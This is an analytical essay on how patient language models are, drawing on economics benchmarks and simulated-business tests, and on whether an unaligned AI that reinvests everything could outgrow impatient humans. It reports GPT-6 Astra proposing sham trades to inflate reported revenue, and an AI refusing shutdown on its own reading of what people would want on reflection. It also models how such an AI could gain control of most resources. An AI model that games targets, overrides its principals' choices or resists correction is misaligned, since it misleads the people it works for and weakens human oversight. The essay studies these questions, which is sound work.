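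Early language models looked less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found it for every model tested. By 2026 the comparison had reversed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found hyperbolic discounting constants of about 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini models, against about 0.013 for people.

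These constants are per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, so $100 now is worth as much to the models as $158 in a year, and as much to people as $575 in a year. The models look much more patient than people, but much less patient than GPT-5 did when it treated $105 in a year as equal to $100 now. The questionnaire's 27 fixed questions can place a respondent only within a broad range. The human figure needs the same caution as the high discount rates from the Danish experiment.

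Some models don't have a consistent discount rate to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose. *EconEvals* found that models released later made more consistent choices, so studies may disagree partly because they tested different models.

Assigned roles affect the patience of only some models. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models when they would accept a delay to get 20 cents instead of slightly less. Only the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, changed their choices strongly when told to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Both waited longer in the role of a finance minister and took money sooner in a national disaster. GPT-4o sometimes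 shifted in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. Because only 20 cents was at stake, the results don't show how a model would handle a large investment.

Job search is a less direct test of patience. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), a model plays an unemployed worker who gets one wage offer a day and can accept it permanently or wait for a better one. The lowest wage it accepts implies a discount factor. The models were small ones that anyone can download, and their average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 a day, an effective horizon of one to five days.

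The estimate is hard to take literally as a measure of patience, because the prompt told the model to maximize its lifetime income. A model that underestimates the value of waiting accepts an offer too early, just as an impatient one does. The estimate also depended heavily on wording. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised it by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.52 for OLMo 2. Assigning personas to the models made almost no difference.

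The most patient result comes from a study of financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. The saving GPT-5.2 recommended fits a yearly discount factor of 1.034. A factor above 1 means later consumption counts for more than present consumption, and at 1.034, consumption twenty years away counts almost twice as much as consumption today. Results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

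The advice often relied on rules of thumb, such as round-number saving rates and fixed withdrawals in retirement, and left retirees spending too little. The high discount factor may therefore reflect the cautious habits of financial advice more than any weighing of the present against the future. GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, discounted at 4.9 percent a year when choosing between two sums for a user.

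Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested how models handle a fixed end date. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years for someone with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum 95 to 100 percent of the time, while a small Qwen model chose the larger one about half the time. Adding a fixed pattern to the small model's internal activity multiplied its odds of preferring long-term answers to short-term ones by about 3.4. Patience in such a model can therefore be partly adjusted after training.

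### Stated, borrowed and trained patience

Some of these tests ask a model what it would prefer, and its answer may not match how it acts. Others have the model choose or advise for a user. The model then adopts a preference on the user's behalf, and *EconEvals* shows that a single sentence in the prompt can replace that preference.

The discount factor γ used in training applies only within an episode. With γ = 0.99 and ten-second steps, a reward a day away has almost no weight. A model trained this way can still advise a user to wait five years for a larger sum, because the advice is a single answer that is rewarded immediately. The same is true of a model trained with MONA's one-step horizon. A measured discount rate of 5 percent a year is therefore not evidence about γ, and γ does not predict the measured rate.

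### Running a business

Simulated businesses show what models do with money over hundreds of decisions. They test whether a model can accumulate when told to, but they do not measure how much it values the future. The instructions usually tell the model to maximize a total on a fixed date, and it has nothing to consume before then, which puts it in the position of a turnpike planner.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model stocks a vending machine, sets its prices, and is scored on its final net worth. Models of that time struggled as the runs lengthened, and even the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on average stopped making sales before the run ended. An agent that stops restocking may look as if it is hoarding cash when it has only lost track of its business.

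Later versions count unsold stock differently, which affects how long it makes sense to reinvest. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that version runs for a simulated year and scores only the final money balance. *AutoVend* (2026) gives the model $40,000, 20 machines and 180 days, and counts unexpired stock at cost. Suppose an item costs $1 and sells for $2 with probability p before the end. If only money counts, buying it is worthwhile when p is above one half. If unsold stock counts at cost, then ignoring storage costs and spoilage, buying is worthwhile at any p above zero. A model that stops buying in the last weeks may simply be responding to the scoring rule.

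*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent scores. Six agents run farms, coffee roasters and shops that trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, starts with $7,000 and tries to maximize its net income.

| Model | Net income | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% |
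| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% |
| Simple rule-based program | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% |
| Program that only waits | −$2,806 | $0 | 0% |

Hoarding cash is costly here, since a roaster that does nothing loses 40 percent of its starting cash to fixed expenses. All the models reinvested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sold goods that had cost it about $17,000, and GPT-6 Astra sold goods that had cost it about $27,000, so both must have spent sales income on more stock. Gemini 3.8 Flash also sold goods that had cost it about $21,000, but it lost money. The leaders did better because they charged more, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also paid far less for its inputs.

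A roaster can also buy one permanent increase in capacity, which pays off only if it is in place early enough and the extra coffee sells. For example, an increase that cost $1,800 and added $30 of profit a day would have to be in place by day 30 to pay for itself. Net income also depends on other decisions, so a high score is weak evidence that a model plans investments well.

The agents' target also matters. When Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, which raises reported revenue without adding real value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

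## An AI that serves impatient people against one that saves everything

In simulated businesses such as CoffeeBench, a model can reinvest its income until near the end because nobody draws on the money. When an AI works for real people, they want to spend some of what it earns, whereas an AI that answers to nobody could reinvest everything. If the two compete for long enough, this spending alone may determine which one controls more resources.

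### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

Christiano's post on the strategy-stealing assumption starts from a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1 percent. It adopts researcher Jessica Taylor's argument that humans should then end up with 99 percent of influence over the long-run future. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group ends up with as much influence as the AI.

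The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and control that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't require spying on the AI. As Christiano explains in the comments, the humans' own AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy. The symmetry argument also treats influence as a fixed total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But if an AI can threaten to destroy things that humans value more than it does, humans may have to make concessions, and they can't make the same threat in return.

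Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the eleventh is that humans may care less than the AI about the long term. As a first approximation, he considers only the part of people's preferences that concerns the distant future. If humans devote a tenth of their resources to the distant future, the AI may end up with about 10 percent of influence instead of 1 percent. He calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and adds that a majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

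### Three ways to spend on the present

Whether the advantage is one-time depends on how people spend. The following calculations are illustrations and don't come from Christiano's post. Humans start with 99 units of resources and the AI with 1. Both earn the same return, and the AI reinvests everything.

Suppose first that humans set aside nine-tenths of their 99 units for present wants, one time only, and invest the rest as the AI does. They then have 9.9 units invested and the AI has 1, so the AI holds 1/10.9, or about 9 percent, of the total invested. That share never changes. This one-time split matches Christiano's description.

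If humans instead spend 1 percent of their wealth every year, their wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the AI's. After t years, the ratio of human to AI wealth is

99 × e^(−0.01t)

and the two sides are equal after ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. After 30 years, however, the AI has only about 1.3 percent of the total.

A third possibility is that humans spend a fixed amount c every year, however rich they become. With a return of r, their wealth after t years is

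(99 − c/r) × e^(rt) + c/r

They would need to invest c/r at the start to fund spending of c every year forever, so in the long run the spending reduces their holdings as much as giving up c/r units at the start would. With a 5 percent return and spending of 1.5 units a year, that is 30 units, which leaves 69, and the AI's share settles at 1/70, or 1.4 percent.

| Years | Nine-tenths set aside once | 1% of wealth spent each year | 1.5 units spent each year |
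|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 230 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| 460 | 9.2% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 1.4% |

The table gives the AI's share of invested resources. After thirty years, the last two columns are the same to one decimal place, so that much data might not be enough to tell which rule people were following. People who spend a fixed amount spend more at first, 1.5 units a year against about 1. The columns differ later, because after a century people who spend 1 percent of their wealth are spending 54 units a year.

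Humans can spend a fixed amount each year and keep most of the wealth only if that amount is well below their income. At a 5 percent return, their 99 units yield 4.95 a year. If they spend 4 units a year, the AI's share of total wealth settles at 5 percent. If they spend all 4.95, their wealth never grows and the AI catches up in 92 years.

Humans also differ in how much they save. Suppose nine-tenths of human wealth belongs to people who spend 1 percent of it each year, and the other tenth belongs to people who save everything, as the AI does. The AI's share is 1.3 percent after 30 years and 8.5 percent after 460, and it levels off at about 9 percent. The long-run result is the same as setting aside nine-tenths once, because the impatient people's share eventually becomes negligible.

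This helps reconcile the one-time advantage with an earlier post by Christiano. *Why might the future be good?* (2013) argues that natural selection favours patience, and predicts that, given efficient selection, the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. If patience keeps increasing influence, an AI more patient than every human should gain without limit. Its gain is limited only if some humans match its patience, and the limit depends on how much those humans own. If they hold 1 percent of human wealth instead of 10, the AI ends up with half of all influence.

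### How long the contest lasts

If people instead spend a fixed share s of their income, the change in their initial lead depends only on total growth, not on the number of years. By the time the AI's resources have grown G-fold, the people's resources have grown G^(1−s)-fold, so their lead has shrunk by a factor of G^s.

The next table shows the AI's share once it has grown a billionfold. This takes about 414 years at a 5 percent return and about 69 years at 30 percent.

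| What humans spend | 5% return | 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of wealth a year | 39% | 2.0% |
| 10% of income | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 25% of income | 64% | 64% |
| 1.5 units a year | 1.4% | 1.1% |

If growth has a ceiling, such as the energy and matter within reach, fast growth protects people who spend a small fraction of their wealth, because the economy reaches the ceiling before their spending adds up to much. It does not protect people who spend a fixed share of their income, because their spending rises with the return on their wealth.

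After a one-time set-aside, a tax would have to take about 89 percent of the AI's resources to return it to a 1 percent share. If humans spend 1 percent of their wealth each year, an annual tax of 1 percent on the AI's wealth would keep the ratio of its wealth to theirs constant. Impatient voters have a reason to support such taxes because the revenue arrives immediately. But the AI could move or hide its capital, as human owners might, and it would become harder to tax as its share grew. Taxing it is easiest in the first decades, when its share has barely changed and few people would see a need to.

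*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) proves a related result for several AIs that care about human welfare to different degrees. Competition among the AIs can help people, because the AIs bid up the human share until the winner gains nothing by winning. The effect reverses if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A single AI with any resources, and with concern for humans below some threshold, is then enough to push the human share down to people's baseline or below it in finite time. The threshold depends on how much humans value extra resources at that baseline. The more generous side falls further behind every year, as it does when it spends a fixed fraction of its wealth.

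### What counts as a short-term preference

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai called the treatment of the eleventh failure too glib. He argued that people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term much more weight, in which case even a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs could make them lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI might give them new ways to ruin it. He was particularly worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, which he distinguished from opting out of the competition.

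In the example above, the unaligned AI's share rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent if humans consume 10 of their 99 units, but to 11 percent if they entrust those 10 units to the AI.

Dai also suspected that the advantage might recur if people's values are inconsistent over time. For example, each generation might set aside nine-tenths of its resources for itself and expect the next generation to start saving. After the first generation does this, humans have 9.9 units left for every unit the AI has. After the second, they have 0.99, slightly less than the AI has.

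Dai's broader objection was that human users will make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. If an aligned AI respects those mistakes because it defers to its users' short-term preferences, it will do much worse than an AI that understands their goals and plans for them. Christiano replied that "short-term preferences" include wanting to stay in control and to gain flexible influence.

Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings used much narrower examples, such as an AI that learns its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described a step in training, and that the AI people deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, whose valuation of resources would reflect everything that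 unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

Dai then asked how an AI without a long-term goal could use the same planning procedure as one that works backwards from such a goal. Christiano replied that, in the worst case, the aligned AI should do no worse than one that looks for a strategy useful for many long-term goals. This reply depends on instrumental convergence. The aligned AI can take the best first steps without knowing what its users will eventually want if those steps are similar for different goals. But it may gather the wrong things if the steps differ, as they do for the planner that needs two-hundred-year-old oaks.

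Christiano and Dai did not settle what happens when users fail to see that a resource is valuable, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano argued that users who expect other agents' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to gather those resources too. Dai compared the users' position to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is taking better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to another program that plays to win. MONA has a similar limit, because its training rewards an investment only if the overseer foresees the benefit.

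Another commenter worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people junk food, which they enjoy and avoid only for long-term reasons. Christiano said that he meant preferences about the near future, and that people rank near-future events partly by their later consequences. His definition therefore covers people who care about the future but can't plan for it well. But if people understand the trade-off between spending and saving and still prefer to spend, an AI that accurately serves their short-term preferences will spend their resources, and the resources of an AI that saves everything will grow faster than theirs.

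### Values with a competitive advantage

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose a long competition even if people could align AI perfectly without any disadvantage. He separates the disadvantage of having to direct an AI towards chosen values from the disadvantage of the values themselves. Impatience is a disadvantage of the second kind, because it would slow accumulation even for someone with a perfectly obedient AI.

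Carlsmith also distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. Both sides of an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have reason to make a deal, and better technology may help them keep it. He is fairly optimistic about such cases.

His main example of the harder problem is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. Even an AI that wants only paperclips would object to this waste, because it needs the galaxy's matter for paperclips. It could agree with humans to avoid the waste, but the locust has no reason to join such an agreement.

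Patient people who postpone all enjoyment could in principle keep up with the paperclip AI, since both would save until near the end and differ only in what they finally build. The locust might outpace them both, because it doesn't need to have anything left at the end.

Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps, including a refusal to lie or steal, the need to protect fragile human bodies, and taking time to reflect, which would affect a long contest differently. Keeping a fixed number of people alive is like spending a fixed amount each year, so it takes a smaller share of wealth as wealth grows. Refusing to lie may lower the return on every later investment, and that loss compounds, like spending a fixed fraction of wealth each year. Pausing to reflect is a one-time loss if the pause ends, though a rival may claim resources in the meantime.

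The usual remedy is to restrict competition, for example by banning locust-like agents or limiting military power and expansion. Carlsmith finds this frightening because the controls could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restriction. He concedes that he chose the locust from all possible value systems, and that real competition might never produce such an agent.

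A commenter on Carlsmith's transcript thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. With easier defence, impatient people could keep what they already had, and the faster-growing AI would gain mainly from resources that nobody owned yet. The commenter also thought that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

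### Whether long-range planning adds an advantage

The comparison so far assumes that both sides earn the same return. An AI that plans further ahead than people can might earn more, but Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect it to have little extra advantage over humans who have powerful short-term AIs. In their thought experiment, a human chief executive runs one firm with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely.

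Barak and Edelman call a task short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, like a bridge design or a piece of software. Maximizing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a strategy for it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that an AI takeover would require that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals be powerful. Otherwise, people could match them by using AIs with short-term goals.

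They doubt this mainly because long-range prediction is hard for everyone. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Company strategy may be similar. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

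The Swedish figures are weak evidence about machines. Companies choose executives for several qualities at once, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence always helps, and the data cover only the human range of intelligence. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that science also depends on long-term plans, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman completed. Another noted that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works. The essay's remark that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and simple settings is out of date, since developers now use it to train language models for long tasks.

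Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument is about skill at planning and doesn't change the effect of spending. Reinvesting all income is a simple rule that needs no foresight. An AI that follows it catches up in 460 years with humans who spend 1 percent of their wealth each year, even if its investments are no better. Barak and Edelman's argument does support Christiano's premise that human groups can gain influence as effectively as an AI of the same size.

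If they are wrong, and better planning earns the AI one extra percentage point a year, the 460 years fall to 230. The other spending rules also stop protecting people's lead. Humans lose it in about 230 years after a one-time set-aside of nine-tenths, and in roughly 420 years if they spend 1.5 units a year. A lasting difference in returns matters at least as much as the difference in patience.

### What a loyal AI should do for an impatient principal

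A loyal AI could obey its principals. If they want to spend their wealth, understand the consequences, and don't care who controls resources in three centuries, falling behind is no loss by their own standards. An AI that quietly saved the money would be working against them.

An AI can obey impatient owners and still keep everything invested at first if they can borrow to consume early. Suppose humans borrow each year to spend 1 percent of their net wealth, at the same 5 percent rate that their assets earn. The assets their AI manages then grow as fast as those of an AI that spends nothing. But the debt is 26 percent of the assets after 30 years and 90 percent after 230. Although borrowing preserves control for a time, the owners' own share shrinks exactly as if they had sold assets. If the lender is the unaligned AI, it may end up with a claim on most of what the loyal AI manages.

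An AI could also advise its principals to save more, which suits people who are impatient by mistake. Barak and Edelman prefer AI advisers that explain how a decision would improve a measure people can interpret, so that people make the final choice. The case for saving is simple enough to explain this way. But advice can also replace a principal's preferences rather than inform them. For instance, GPT-5.2 recommended saving plans that gave later consumption more weight than present consumption, which few users are likely to have asked for.

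An AI that saves for someone without permission has to act on what it thinks that person would want after reflection. Dai pointed out that such an AI might refuse to shut down if it concluded that the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that it may be better to make AIs always accept correction, even when people would on reflection prefer otherwise, as a safeguard against error.

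He also thought that estimating someone's values and then optimizing for those values is much worse than doing what the person wants, which may mean getting into a good position and asking later. By that standard, an AI could reinvest whatever its principals have not asked to spend, as long as they can see the money and withdraw it at any time.

Principals and their AI might also agree on a spending rule in advance. Very impatient people may prefer a rule that preserves more of their influence. With logarithmic utility, a 5 percent return and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they would rather receive 1.5 units every year than 1 percent of their growing wealth, because the fixed amount is larger for the first ten years. Under the fixed rule, the AI's rival would end up with 1.4 percent of resources instead of nearly everything. The agreement would be hard to keep, however, because after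 thirty years the AI would hold about 339 units for people who receive 1.5 a year, and they would have good reason to demand more. The same problem arises when patient and impatient savers trade.

If one person among billions saves more, the unaligned AI's share hardly changes, so even people who care about the distant future may leave the saving to others. The savings race in Maresca's model, by contrast, gives households a reason to save more. Their efforts cancel out within the model, but they would not cancel out against an AI outside the race, because the extra savings would raise the resources of humans as a group.
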